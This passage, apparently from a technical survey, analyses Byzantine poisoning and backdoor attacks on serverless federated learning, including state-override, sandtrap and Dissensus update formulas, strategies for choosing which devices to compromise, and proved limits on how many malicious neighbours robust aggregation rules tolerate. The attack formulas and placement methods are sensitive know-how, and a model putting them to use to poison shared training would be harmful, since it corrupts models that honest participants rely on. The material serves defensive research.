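About 9 devices in 1,000 therefore have a malicious majority among their neighbours. Such a device holds six models, its own and five from neighbours, and at least three are malicious. No aggregation rule can meet Allouah and colleagues' definition of robustness when at least half the models are malicious. The share of devices with a malicious majority falls from 28 in 1,000 with three neighbours to about one in 7,000 with ten.

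An attacker who chooses which devices to compromise can outvote many more honest devices than one who compromises devices at random. In a network of 1,000 devices, 100 malicious devices placed at random outvote about 8 of the 900 honest ones. Those 100 devices together have 500 links, and outvoting an honest device takes only three. If the network has a suitable shape, the same number of malicious devices could therefore outvote as many as 166 honest ones.

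*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) calls the overall share of Byzantine devices irrelevant in a network without a server. It instead measures the weight that honest devices give to their links with Byzantine ones. One malicious device with heavily weighted links to every other device can do more harm than many with lightly weighted links at the edge of the network.

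### A different message for each neighbour

In the gossip example near the start, device A ended up with $0.92 + 0.1x$, where $x$ was the value that the roadside unit E sent. If E knows the 0.92, it can give A any value it likes. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, call this the state-override attack. To make device $i$ adopt the model $\theta$, the attacker $b$ sends it

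$$x_{b \to i} = \frac{\theta - \sum_{j\,\text{honest}} W_{ij}\, z_j}{W_{ib}} ,$$

where the sum includes device $i$'s own model. For $\theta = 0$, E sends A the value −9.2. Its other neighbours receive different models from their own neighbours, so E has to send each of them a different number. Under plain averaging, all of them hold E's chosen model after a single round.

E can also use this formula to cut one device off from the rest. If E wants A to stay at its own value of 1.0, it sends $(1.0 - 0.92)/0.1 = 0.8$. Honest device B sent the same value, so no test that checks each message separately would catch it. A learns nothing from its neighbours in that round, while E sends the others ordinary-looking updates that leave out A's contribution. Raynal and colleagues named this the sandtrap attack.

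Dissensus, which He and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, pushes neighbours apart. The attacker sends device $i$

$$x_{b \to i} = z_i - \varepsilon\, \frac{\sum_{k\,\text{honest}} W_{ik}(z_k - z_i)}{\sum_{b'\,\text{malicious}} W_{ib'}} .$$

The numerator is the honest neighbours' pull on the device, and the attacker pulls the other way $\varepsilon$ times as hard. A's honest neighbours pull it up by 0.02. At $\varepsilon = 1$, E sends 0.8, so A doesn't move, as in the sandtrap. At $\varepsilon = 3$, E sends 0.4 and A falls to 0.96, away from the honest neighbours' average of 1.03.

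A robust rule slows these attacks but may not stop them. Raynal and colleagues tested their attack against self-centred clipping, which limits how far each received model can lie from the device's own. They trained a digit classifier on eight honest devices and one malicious one, with the digit classes divided among the devices. One network was a torus, a grid whose edges wrap round so that every device has four neighbours. Another was a dumbbell, two tightly connected groups joined by a narrow connection. The "ideal" clipping limit requires knowing which devices are honest. The table gives accuracy after 300 rounds.

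| Network and clipping limit | No attack | State override | Sandtrap, victim | Sandtrap, other devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus, constant | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, ideal | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell, constant | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

In the state-override runs, the attacker steered the honest devices toward a model with every weight at zero, which can only guess. All eight reached it within 150 rounds. The ideal limit failed sooner than the constant one because it grows with the distance between honest models, and the attack increased that distance. In the sandtrap runs, the victim's model could recognize little beyond the few digit classes in its own data. The other devices' models also did worse, partly because they lost the benefit of the victim's data and, in the dumbbell network, because the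 victim was the link between the groups.

The attacker in these runs could read every message in the network, which Raynal and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. But an attacker who wants to override one device needs to read only the updates that device receives. If honest devices broadcast their updates, the attacker could overhear them and then send its own update to the victim over a one-to-one link.

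### Pushing the network apart along its weakest links

The Dissensus attack is designed only for its effect on the next step. If it makes the models of two well-connected devices differ, the difference soon shrinks, because both devices average their models with those of their common neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues designed the Spectral Heterogeneity attack to create the disagreement that lasts longest.

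The attack uses the Fiedler vector, a list with one number per honest device that mathematicians use to divide a network into two weakly linked parts. Devices with positive numbers fall in one part and those with negative numbers in the other. If $e_i$ is device $i$'s number, the attackers push device $i$ in the direction

$$a_i = e_i \sum_k e_k z_k .$$

Suppose four honest devices in a line have values 2, 1, 0 and −1. The second and third values each equal the average of their neighbours, so Dissensus pushes only the end devices. The Fiedler vector of the line is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Multiplying each device's value by its entry in this vector and adding the results gives 2.23. Each push is 2.23 times the device's entry, which gives 1.46, 0.60, −0.60 and −1.46. Spectral Heterogeneity therefore also pushes the two middle devices apart, at the link that joins the halves.

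Gaucher and colleagues tested this on two fully connected groups of 13 honest devices. They linked the groups and varied the number of malicious neighbours each honest device had. The attackers searched for the push that most harmed each device under the rule in use. On handwritten digits, Spectral Heterogeneity raised the training loss of ClippedGossip, IOS and a rule related to Nearest Neighbour Averaging more than Dissensus or *A Little Is Enough* did. Gaucher and colleagues' own rule, CS+, performed well. However, they ran each learning experiment only once, and on CIFAR-10 a change in training loss under Spectral Heterogeneity or Dissensus did not always come with a change in accuracy.

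He and colleagues tested the Dissensus attack on a dumbbell network, in which two groups of devices are joined by a few links. As the weight of the malicious links rose, averaging the models of all honest devices gave worse results than averaging within either group, because the two groups had settled on different models. A device that compared its model only with those of its own group would have found nothing wrong.

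An attacker at a bridge between two groups may be able to keep them from computing the correct average just by pretending to be connected to a third group. He et al. describe two large groups, A and B, joined by one honest link, with a single malicious device linked to both. Everyone in A holds 0. If everyone in B also holds 0, the malicious device can pretend to be connected to a third group whose members all hold 1. If everyone in B holds 1, it can pretend that the third group holds 0. In both cases, A's devices see one neighbouring group at 0 and another at 1, but the true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Whatever value they settle on will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. This is true however large the groups are, even though the attacker controls only two links.

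### Learned attacks on neighbours' models

The attacks above follow a formula, whereas Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning*, train a neural network to generate the malicious update. They extend the graph autoencoder from *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning* to networks without a server. Their main addition is a message-passing network, which repeatedly updates its description of each received model using the descriptions of related ones. As in the earlier attack, the attacker then falsifies the relations between the models to produce its update, while limiting how far that update differs from honest ones in direction and distance.

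Li and colleagues simulated 40 honest devices and five or ten malicious ones, using support vector machines on three image datasets. The average training loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 3 to 5 with five attackers and to 13 with ten. With ten attackers, accuracy on handwritten digits was 21.3 per cent lower when devices were connected in a ring, where each has two neighbours, than in a grid. Each attacker needed less than two seconds of computation per round on a desktop processor.

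The abstract reports that the attack cuts accuracy by 49.5 per cent, but in the results this figure comes from a comparison with a weaker attack, using photographs of house numbers, rather than with training without an attack. The evidence that the attack evades detection is indirect, because Li and colleagues plotted how similar the malicious and honest updates were but did not run a defence that could reject them. Although the attack is meant to isolate users, its formulas produce one update per attacker and the experiments measure general accuracy. Raynal and colleagues' sandtrap provides much clearer evidence of isolation. *DMPA* (2025) proposes another poisoning attack for serverless learning, based on differences between models.

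### Honest devices as relays

An honest device that averages in a poisoned model passes part of that model to its neighbours in its next update. The neighbours have no reason to treat the device as malicious, because it has followed the protocol. The attack therefore reaches devices with no malicious neighbours.

How far a poisoned value spreads depends on how strongly honest training corrects it. Suppose an attacker at the end of a long line of devices always sends 1, and every honest device would otherwise hold 0. In each round, a device takes the equal average of its own value and its two neighbours' values, then local training removes a share $p$ of the result. The values settle so that each device holds a fixed fraction of the previous device's value. At $p = 0.1$ the fraction is 57 per cent, so a device five links from the attacker ends up with about 6 per cent of the attacker's value.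 At $p = 0.01$ the fraction is 84 per cent, and the same device ends up with about 42 per cent. If training corrects none of the error ($p = 0$), every device's value approaches 1.

A backdoor on rare inputs is well suited to relaying, because few honest devices have data that would correct it. A backdoor on common inputs or a crude attack on overall accuracy should fade sooner, at least when there are few attackers.

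### Choosing which devices to compromise

If the effect of poisoning fades with distance, attackers should gain by spreading out. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on simulated D2D networks in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*. Their method, MaxSpAN-FL, divides the number of devices by the number of attackers and gives every device a region of about that size, made up of its closest devices. It picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the device whose region overlaps least with those already chosen. A second version then lets attackers move to better-connected neighbours.

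The random geometric networks were the most like short-range radio. The researchers scattered 25 devices over a square and linked those close together. Five malicious devices altered their training images to raise the model's error. When all devices had similar data, final accuracy on clothing images was 21.4 per cent with randomly placed attackers, 20.6 per cent with spread-out attackers and 19.9 per cent with hopping. The last two strategies reduced final accuracy only slightly more than random placement, but they did damage sooner. Attacking from the most central devices was less effective, leaving accuracy at 34.3 per cent, because such devices are often close together and poison the same neighbours.

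In networks with links placed at random regardless of distance, it hardly mattered which devices the attacker chose. The advantage of choosing particular devices also shrank when devices held different data. None of these networks used a robust aggregation rule, so the study measures how poison spreads without a defense.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, replaced distance with a direct calculation of how much malicious material reaches honest devices. They call it Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI). For a set $B$ of malicious devices, a set $H$ of honest ones and $T$ rounds of training,

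$$\Phi_T(W,B) = \frac{1}{|H|}\,\mathbf{1}_H^{\top}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t\right)\mathbf{1}_B .$$

$W$ is the matrix of gossip weights, and $\mathbf{1}_B$ is a vector with a 1 for each malicious device and a 0 for each honest one. The entry of $W^t$ for devices $i$ and $k$ is the share of $k$'s model that reaches $i$ in exactly $t$ steps, by any route. BPI sums these shares over all malicious senders, then averages the sums over the honest devices.

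Three devices in a line are enough to see how it works. Under Metropolis weights, each link has a weight of 1/3, the end devices keep 2/3 of their own value and the middle one keeps 1/3. With two rounds of training:

| Malicious device | Share reaching honest devices in one step | Share reaching them in two steps | BPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 1/3 to the middle, 0 to the far end | 1/3 to the middle, 1/9 to the far end | 7/18 ≈ 0.39 |
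| The middle | 1/3 to each end | 1/3 to each end | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

The 1/9 is poison that reaches the far end only through the honest middle device. If the malicious device shifts everything it sends by 1, and nothing else changes the models, the honest models drift by an average of 0.39 or 0.67 after two rounds.

There are more than two million ways to choose five devices out of 50, so Gabrielli and Tolomei add one device at a time, always the one that increases BPI most, and then swap single devices until no swap helps. In their main tests, 5 of 50 devices were malicious, training lasted 30 rounds, and the devices combined models by plain averaging. The attackers planted a backdoor by adding a white square to a fifth of their training digits and labelling these as 0. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the honest devices and five runs.

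| Network | Random placement | Most links | Spread out (MaxSpAN-FL) | BPI with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Ten groups with more links between them | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| A few hubs, many small devices | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Five loose communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
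| Links between nearby devices | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Choosing the devices with the most links works on networks with hubs, and spreading the choices out works on networks with many similar groups, but these simple methods do poorly on other networks. BPI is the best or nearly the best method on every network. The differences between methods are largest on networks with hubs or a dense core. A vehicle network might have this structure if a few roadside units had far more links than the cars around them.

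### BALANCE with the attackers moved

These calculations assume plain averaging, but Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, in which a device accepts a neighbour's model only if it is within a certain distance of its own, and that distance shrinks during training. They took two 20-device networks from Fang and colleagues' original evaluation and changed only which four devices were malicious. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2 to 99.8 per cent on a random graph and from 16.0 to 82.4 per cent on a ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse than plain averaging, perhaps because it filtered out honest models and kept malicious ones that stayed within the limit.

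Honest devices on a ring stay connected to one another only if all the attackers sit side by side. Any other placement splits the honest devices into separate groups, which violates the condition under which Fang and colleagues proved their guarantees.

The settings were also far more permissive than usual. Gabrielli and Tolomei let the acceptance limit fall from 150 to 91 per cent of the length of a device's own model, while Fang and colleagues mostly used 30 to 11 per cent. At 150 per cent, a device would accept a model with every weight at zero. Neighbours' models also counted for 75 per cent of each update, up from 50. Both placements used the same settings, so the experiment still shows that moving the attackers can turn a modest backdoor into a nearly complete one. It doesn't show how large this effect would be under the stricter limit.

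An evaluation that places attackers arbitrarily can thus make a defence look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that earlier studies had no common way of placing them. Some placed attackers at random, some attached them to an existing honest network, and one used the last devices in the list as the attackers.

### When devices move

BPI assumes that the attacker knows the whole network, chooses devices before training starts and can count on the links staying the same. These assumptions about the network might roughly hold for fixed sensors in a factory, but they would not hold for vehicles on a motorway. The main tests used handwritten digits, with similar data on every device.

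The closest evidence on changing networks comes from Piaseczny and colleagues, who removed devices and links at random after the attacker had chosen its placement. In the geometric networks, the hopping version of the attack left accuracy at 21.9 per cent when 10 per cent of devices and 2 per cent of links failed. The attack was weaker when 30 per cent of devices and 20 per cent of links failed, leaving accuracy at 27.6 per cent. In networks with hubs, random placement did more harm than the planned placements at all but the lowest failure rates. However, the networks only lost devices and links, and no device gained a new neighbour.

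Changing neighbours could make matters worse by exposing many more devices to a malicious majority. If each device in the earlier network, where 10 per cent of devices are malicious, met five new neighbours at random in every round instead of keeping the same five, attackers would gain nothing from careful placement. The chance of a malicious majority in any one round would still be 0.00856, but over 100 rounds about 58 per cent of devices would face one at least once. In the fixed network, fewer than one per cent do, though they face it in every round. Whether movement helps depends on how quickly honest training repairs the damage from a single bad round.

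Moving devices can also carry poison between unconnected parts of a network. A car, for example, may pick up a backdoor at one junction and take it to another. An attacker who wants a stable position could choose equipment that doesn't move, such as roadside units. To calculate BPI for a network with moving devices, one would replace the powers of $W$ with products of weight tables, using a different table for each round. An attacker would have to predict those tables.

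### Would a server be safer?

Raynal and colleagues argue that serverless learning can never be more robust against malicious participants than learning with a server, although its supporters often present it as the more robust design. If a server caps the size of updates, each of $n$ participants can influence the shared model by at most about $1/n$. Without a server, a malicious neighbour's influence on a device with $d$ neighbours is about $1/d$, which is much larger in a sparse network. The attacker also sees individual models instead of one combined model, and can target specific devices and send them different updates.

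Honest models stay closer together when devices have more links. In a test with nine devices, the Dissensus attack drove honest models furthest apart on a ring and least when all honest devices were directly linked to each other. But linking every device to every other raises the number of messages from the order of $n$ to the order of $n^2$, and an attacker can still send different messages to different devices. Raynal and colleagues showed this with an attacker that returned a slightly noisy copy of whatever it received. Accuracy fell further in the fully connected network, where each device got its own noisy copy, than with a server, which received a single one.

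The argument is convincing for the threat it covers, but it assumes an honest server, and doubts about the server were one of the main reasons for proposing D2D learning.

Distance from the attacker may also protect devices. With a server, a poisoned update that gets through the filter reaches every participant in the next round. But on a ring with one attacker, Gabrielli and Tolomei found that the backdoor worked well near its source and weakened over the following links. Distant devices may therefore be safe for the length of a training run, and an operator might have time to notice the problem. Raynal and colleagues' experiments could hardly have shown this protection, because they used a torus of nine devices, where every device is within two links of the attacker.

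Distance from the attackers protects a device best when the attackers are few and close together, and when training on honest data corrects the error they introduce. An attacker who can choose its positions will try to remove all three conditions. Limiting the spread of poisoned updates also limits the spread of useful knowledge, because both spread through the same averages. For example, a car that has never seen a snowplough depends on distant devices to learn about one, and a backdoor imitates this kind of rare information.

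## How many malicious neighbours a network can tolerate

With a trusted server, the share of malicious devices determines whether a robust rule can limit their influence. Without a server, the links between honest devices also matter. Gaucher and colleagues proved a limit on how many malicious neighbours any algorithm can be guaranteed to withstand, and this limit is lower when the honest devices are more weakly linked.

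### What averaging has to achieve

Suppose the devices in the honest group $H$ start with models $z_i$, whose mean is $\bar z$, and hold models $z_i^+$ after communicating. Gaucher and colleagues call an algorithm r-robust on a network if there is some $r<1$ such that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert z_i^+-\bar z\rVert^2 \;\le\; r\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

for all starting models and whatever the attackers send. After communicating, the honest devices must be closer on average to their true mean than they were before. Agreement alone is not enough. If two honest devices hold 0 and 2, their average squared distance from the mean is 1. If both end up at 2.5, they agree perfectly, but the distance has risen to 2.25.

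This is a weak requirement, since $r$ can be as high as 0.999. If an algorithm doesn't meet it, communicating isn't guaranteed to be any better than not communicating. A stricter requirement is to keep every result within the range spanned by the honest models. With $f$ attackers and a model of $d$ weights, iterative algorithms need at least $(d+2)f+1$ devices to achieve that. For one attacker and a million weights, that is 1,000,003 devices.

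### Two numbers that describe a network

The first number, $b$, measures exposure to attackers. Each honest device has a total weight of links to malicious neighbours, and $b$ is the largest of these totals. Because $b$ is a maximum, one badly placed honest device can determine it for the whole network. If every link has weight 1, $b$ is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest device has.

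The second number describes the links among the honest devices, and comes from a table called the Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one device's links, and each other entry is minus the weight of the link between two devices, or zero if they have none. For three devices in a line, with links of weight 1, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

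Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The second-smallest, here 1, is the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$. An equivalent definition is

$$\mu_2=\min_{\sum_i v_i=0}\;\frac{\sum_{(i,j)}W_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where the upper sum runs over the links. The formula looks for the pattern of disagreement that shows up least across the links. In the line, that pattern is 1, 0, −1, which gives 2/2 = 1. A network in two separate pieces has a connectivity of zero, because each piece can hold its own value without any link showing a difference. Without attackers, gossip with a small enough step size $s$ shrinks the squared disagreement by a factor of at least $1-s\mu_2$ per round, so well-connected networks agree sooner.

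### The limit

Take all networks in which the honest devices have a connectivity of at least $\mu$ and no honest device has more than a weight $b$ of malicious neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues proved that if $2b\ge\mu$, every algorithm fails to be r-robust on at least one network in this class. A guarantee that relies only on these two numbers therefore requires

$$2b<\mu_2 .$$

The proof uses three groups of $m$ devices. Each device is linked to every other device in its own group and to $k$ devices in each of the other two. One group is malicious, but the honest devices aren't given its identity.

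Suppose the first two groups are honest, and every device in the first holds 0 while every device in the second holds 1. The malicious third group sends 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. A device in the first group receives 0 from the third group and 1 from the second, so it cannot rule out that the second group is the malicious one. In that case all honest devices would hold 0, the right side of the definition would be zero, and they would have to stay at 0. The device must therefore keep its value. By the same argument, the second group must stay at 1. No honest device moves, so $r$ cannot be below 1.

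Each honest device in this network has $k$ malicious neighbours, so $b=k$. If each device in the first group has the value 1 and each in the second has −1, the $mk$ links between the groups each contribute $2^2=4$. The sum of squares is $2m$, so the ratio is $4mk/2m=2k$. Gaucher and colleagues show that no other pattern gives a lower ratio, so the connectivity is exactly $2k=2b$.

The result does not depend on the group size $m$, so adding honest neighbours does not help by itself. With $m=1{,}000$ and $k=8$, each honest device has 1,007 honest neighbours and only eight malicious ones, less than 1 per cent of the total. But 999 of the honest neighbours belong to its own group and hold the same value as it does. Only the remaining eight give it information about the other honest group, and the eight malicious neighbours contradict them.

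### From full connection to a ring

If nine honest devices are all linked to one another, their connectivity is 9. The condition $2b<9$ then allows up to four attackers in principle, even if each is linked to every honest device.

A ring of $n$ honest devices has a connectivity of $2-2\cos(2\pi/n)$, which is 0.38 for ten devices. The condition then becomes $b<0.19$, which excludes even one malicious neighbour with a full-weight link. To meet the condition with one such neighbour, a ring needs a connectivity above 2, and only a ring of three, in which all the devices are linked to each other, has that.

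Networks between these extremes may still tolerate few malicious neighbours. In a large network where every device has eight honest neighbours, the connectivity cannot be much above $8-2\sqrt7\approx2.7$, whatever the arrangement of links. That allows one malicious neighbour per device. Short-range radio would usually give lower connectivity because it links devices that are close together. If 100 honest cars on a ring road each reach the four cars ahead and the four behind, each car also has eight neighbours, but the network's connectivity is only about 0.12.

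This does not prove that an attack on the ring would succeed. Gaucher and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the algorithm fails on some network in each class. A particular network may tolerate more attackers than its connectivity suggests, and a proof based on other features of the network could show this. In the ring of ten, $b$ is 1 whether a single attacker is linked to one device or all ten devices have a malicious neighbour, so the theorem treats the two cases alike, although the first is plainly less dangerous.

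### One third without a server, one half with one

In a fully connected network with $|H|$ honest and $|B|$ malicious devices, $\mu_2=|H|$ and $b=|B|$. The condition becomes $|H|>2|B|$, so fewer than one third of all devices may be malicious. This matches a long-known limit in distributed computing.

With a trusted server, the limit on the proportion of malicious devices is one half. Each attacker sends the server only one message per round, so it cannot send one group's value to some devices and another group's value to the rest, as the malicious group does in the proof.

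The two limits also rest on different tests. Beyond the one-half limit, no rule can keep its squared error within any fixed multiple $\kappa$ of the honest variance. For a server that returns the same model to everyone, r-robustness requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, but $\kappa$ must be at least $f/(n-2f)$, which reaches 1 when exactly a third of the devices are malicious. Between one third and one half, such a server can still bring the honest devices to a common model with a bounded error, but it can't guarantee that this model is closer to their true mean than their own models were. A common model is still useful, because without a server, attackers who make up a third of the devices can keep two honest groups apart indefinitely.

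### CS+ and how close it comes

In Gaucher and colleagues' framework for robust gossip, a device applies a rule $F$ to the differences between its own model and those it receives, then moves by $s$ times the result. They require that, for any set $S$ of honest neighbours that leaves out at most a weight $b$,

$$\Big\lVert F-\sum_{j\in S}W_{ij}(z_i-z_j)\Big\rVert^2\le\rho\, b\sum_{j\in S}W_{ij}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2 .$$

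The left side is the squared error compared with gossip among honest devices only, and $\rho$ measures the quality of the rule. If $s$ is at most one over the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue, a round of gossip is r-robust with

$$r=1-s(\mu_2-2\rho b),$$

provided that $2\rho b<\mu_2$. A rule with $\rho=1$ would reach the theoretical limit. Gaucher and colleagues found one, but it has to know which neighbours are malicious. Whether a practical rule can do as well remains open.

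The practical rule CS+ has $\rho=2$ and therefore works if $4b<\mu_2$. With links of weight 1, a device sorts its neighbours' models by their distance from its own and shortens every difference longer than the $2b$-th largest to that length. At most $b$ of the $2b$ largest differences can come from attackers, so at least $b$ come from honest neighbours. The total error is therefore no larger than the combined length of the honest differences among those $2b$.

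In the earlier example, a device at 1.0 receives 0.9, 1.15, 1.3 and −20. With $b=1$, CS+ clips to the second-largest distance, 0.3, so it treats −20 as 0.7. With $s=0.2$, the device moves to 1.01, compared with −3.13 under plain gossip and 1.07 without the attacker. The clipped value cancels the pull of the honest neighbour at 1.3. These five devices are just outside the guarantee, because $4b$ equals the connectivity of the four honest devices, which is 4, rather than being below it.

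The table shows how many attackers each proof allows in a fully connected network.

| Rule | Condition | With 9 honest devices | With 100 honest devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | $2b<\mu_2$ | 4 | 49 |
| CS+ | $4b<\mu_2$ | 2 | 24 |
| Nearest Neighbour Averaging | $8b<\mu_2$ | 1 | 12 |
| IOS | $8b\sqrt{\lvert H\rvert}\le\mu_2$ | 0 | 1 |

CS+ tolerates just under one fifth of all devices being malicious, while the share that IOS is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks with the square root of the number of honest devices.

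The original guarantee for ClippedGossip, from He et al., is also much looser. The proof that disagreement shrinks requires $\sqrt{1-p}+\sqrt{32\,\delta_{\max}}<1$, where $p$ is the share of squared disagreement that one round of honest averaging removes and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight of malicious neighbours at any honest device. Even if one round removed all disagreement, the guarantee would hold only if attackers had less than 1/32 of the weight at each honest device, about 3 per cent. If a round removed a tenth of the squared disagreement, they would need to have less than 0.01 per cent.

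Gaucher and colleagues tested Spectral Heterogeneity on two linked groups of 13 honest devices, with each device linked to eight in the other group. The network's connectivity is 16, so the theoretical limit is below eight malicious neighbours per device, and the CS+ guarantee covers up to three. In one task, the groups started from values around 5 and −5, and the devices only averaged values for 100 rounds. Over six runs per setting, the rules' breakdown points fell in the order the theory predicted, and Nearest Neighbour Averaging failed before the theoretical limit.

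The evidence from actual training is more limited because each experiment was run only once. For the CIFAR-10 test, the paper's text gives one malicious neighbour per device, but its list of settings gives three. If three is correct, $4b$ equals the connectivity of 12 and the guarantee does not apply.

### Why bias builds up over repeated rounds

A server can bring all devices to the same model in one step, whereas gossip on a sparse network takes many rounds. The r-robust guarantee covers only one round, because it measures distance from the mean at the start. Attackers may shift that mean during the first round, and the second round then brings the devices closer to the shifted mean instead of the original.

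The remaining disagreement between the honest models limits each shift, so the attackers lose influence as those models converge. Suppose the attackers can shift the mean by 10 per cent of the current spread in every round. If each round halves the spread, the shifts add up to at most $0.1+0.05+0.025+\dots=0.2$ times the original spread. If agreement is slower and each round leaves 90 per cent of the spread, the attackers have more rounds in which to shift the mean, and the shifts can add up to the whole original spread.

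Gaucher and colleagues bound the squared shift after any number of rounds by

$$\frac{4\delta}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2}$$

times the initial variance. Here $\delta=2\rho b/\mu_2$ measures how close the network is to the rule's breakdown point, and $\gamma$ is the connectivity divided by the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue. The honest devices still reach agreement, but on a sparse network the model they agree on may be farther from their original mean than their own models were.

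Despite this, several gossip rounds between training steps can be better than one. Disagreement between devices also harms training, and further rounds reduce it, though they add radio traffic. With heterogeneous data, part of the error bound remains however long training continues. This part grows like $1/\gamma^2$ with one gossip round per step. With enough rounds it grows like $\delta/\gamma$, leaving aside constants and factors of $1-\delta$. At $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, those expressions are 100 and 2.

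### What moving devices change

The main theorem assumes that devices exchange models in synchronous rounds over a fixed network, and CS+ also requires the value of $b$. Synchrony is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. If a device waited for every message, an attacker could halt it by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues instead let the device proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$. The proved condition for CS+ then tightens from $4b<\mu_2$ to $8b<\mu_2$.

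Finding out whether a network meets the condition is harder, because both $b$ and the connectivity of the honest devices depend on which devices are malicious, and no device has that information. Gabrielli and Tolomei note that the attackers' placement makes no difference in a network with a server or one where every device is connected to every other, but moving the same attackers within a sparse network can change whether the network is within the limit.

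Devices cannot rely on mapping the network either. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) points out that a malicious participant could hide honest neighbours or invent links. Metropolis weights avoid part of the problem, because they allow a safe step size of 1/2 on any network and limit how much weight a neighbour can gain by lying about its links. A device still has to guess how many of its neighbours are malicious.

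*Operating Regimes of Decentralized Learning Under Mobility and Bandwidth Constraints* (2026) models a network of moving devices as a graph whose links change from round to round, so a single value of $\mu_2$ cannot describe it. Theorists have an exact condition for the simpler problem of agreeing on a value without any training. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) reports that with up to $F$ malicious devices in total, the changing network has to be "jointly $(2F+1)$-robust". Roughly, groups of honest devices need enough contact with devices outside their group over each stretch of time, though not at every moment.

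Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, proved a result for training that needs neither a fixed network nor a known $b$. Leaving out a regularisation term, each device computes

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t-\eta_t\Big(\nabla F_i(w_i^t)+\lambda\sum_{j\in N_i^t}\operatorname{sign}(w_i^t-w_j^t)\Big),$$

where $N_i^t$ is its current set of neighbours. The sign is 1 or −1 for each weight, so every neighbour pulls with the same strength $\lambda$, however far away its model is. The device at 1.0 that receives 0.9, 1.15, 1.3 and −20 feels two pulls up and two down, and its neighbours leave it where it is.

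Links may appear and disappear, as long as those between honest devices recur often enough to form a connected network on average. The models then approach a neighbourhood of the best model. The size of this neighbourhood grows with $\lambda^2$ and the number of weights in the model, and rarer links require a larger $\lambda$. For changing networks, the bound also contains a term from honest neighbours that remains even without attackers. The proof requires strongly convex error functions, so it does not cover neural networks.

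In Peng and colleagues' simulation, three of 30 devices were malicious and each link was active in 1 or 0.5 per cent of rounds. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits was almost the same as on a fixed network. But the attackers set every weight to 100, a crude attack that this rule is designed to contain.

*Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar penalty with a way of reducing gradient noise. Each device measures only a few components of its gradient per round and keeps its earlier estimates of the others. The penalty needed for agreement does not depend on the number of attackers, although a larger penalty increases the remaining error. The proof also requires strong convexity and assumes that the set of active links is drawn independently in each round.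 This assumption fits random radio failures better than traffic, where two cars in range of each other will probably still be in range a second later. Hu and colleagues leave the effect of message delays to future work.

Devices can also change neighbours deliberately. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each device requests models from $s$ randomly chosen devices in every round and combines them with a robust rule. Because the receiver chooses, attackers cannot send their updates to everyone. With high probability, no honest device ever draws more than a calculable number of attackers, and the proof covers neural networks with smooth error functions.

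The required sample is large, but it grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For 1,000 devices, 10 per cent of them malicious, the paper's simplest sufficient condition gives 594 requests per device per round for 99 per cent certainty over 1,000 rounds. For 100,000 devices, it gives 732. The method also needs a common clock, and each device must have an equal chance of reaching any other in the network, which is impossible for a car limited to its radio neighbours.

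El Mrini and colleagues allow almost half of all devices to be malicious in their threat model, but their convergence theorem can apply only if fewer than one in eight of the models that a device combines are malicious. This is because the theorem needs a rule with $\kappa$ below 1/6, and $\kappa$ cannot be lower than $f/(n-2f)$. Their experiments exceeded this limit and still gave good results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with up to 20 per cent attackers.

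## Why unusual honest data looks like poisoning

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposed the mimic attack, in which every malicious device copies the updates of the same honest device. No filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The copies do harm by giving that device's data several times its proper weight. In a test on handwritten digits sorted by class, with five malicious devices among 25, accuracy was 93 per cent under plain averaging, 64 per cent under the coordinate-wise median and 37 per cent under Krum.

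Even without copying, an attacker with made-up pictures of a rare vehicle can send an update identical to that of an honest car with rare pictures of snowploughs.

### The error that no rule can avoid

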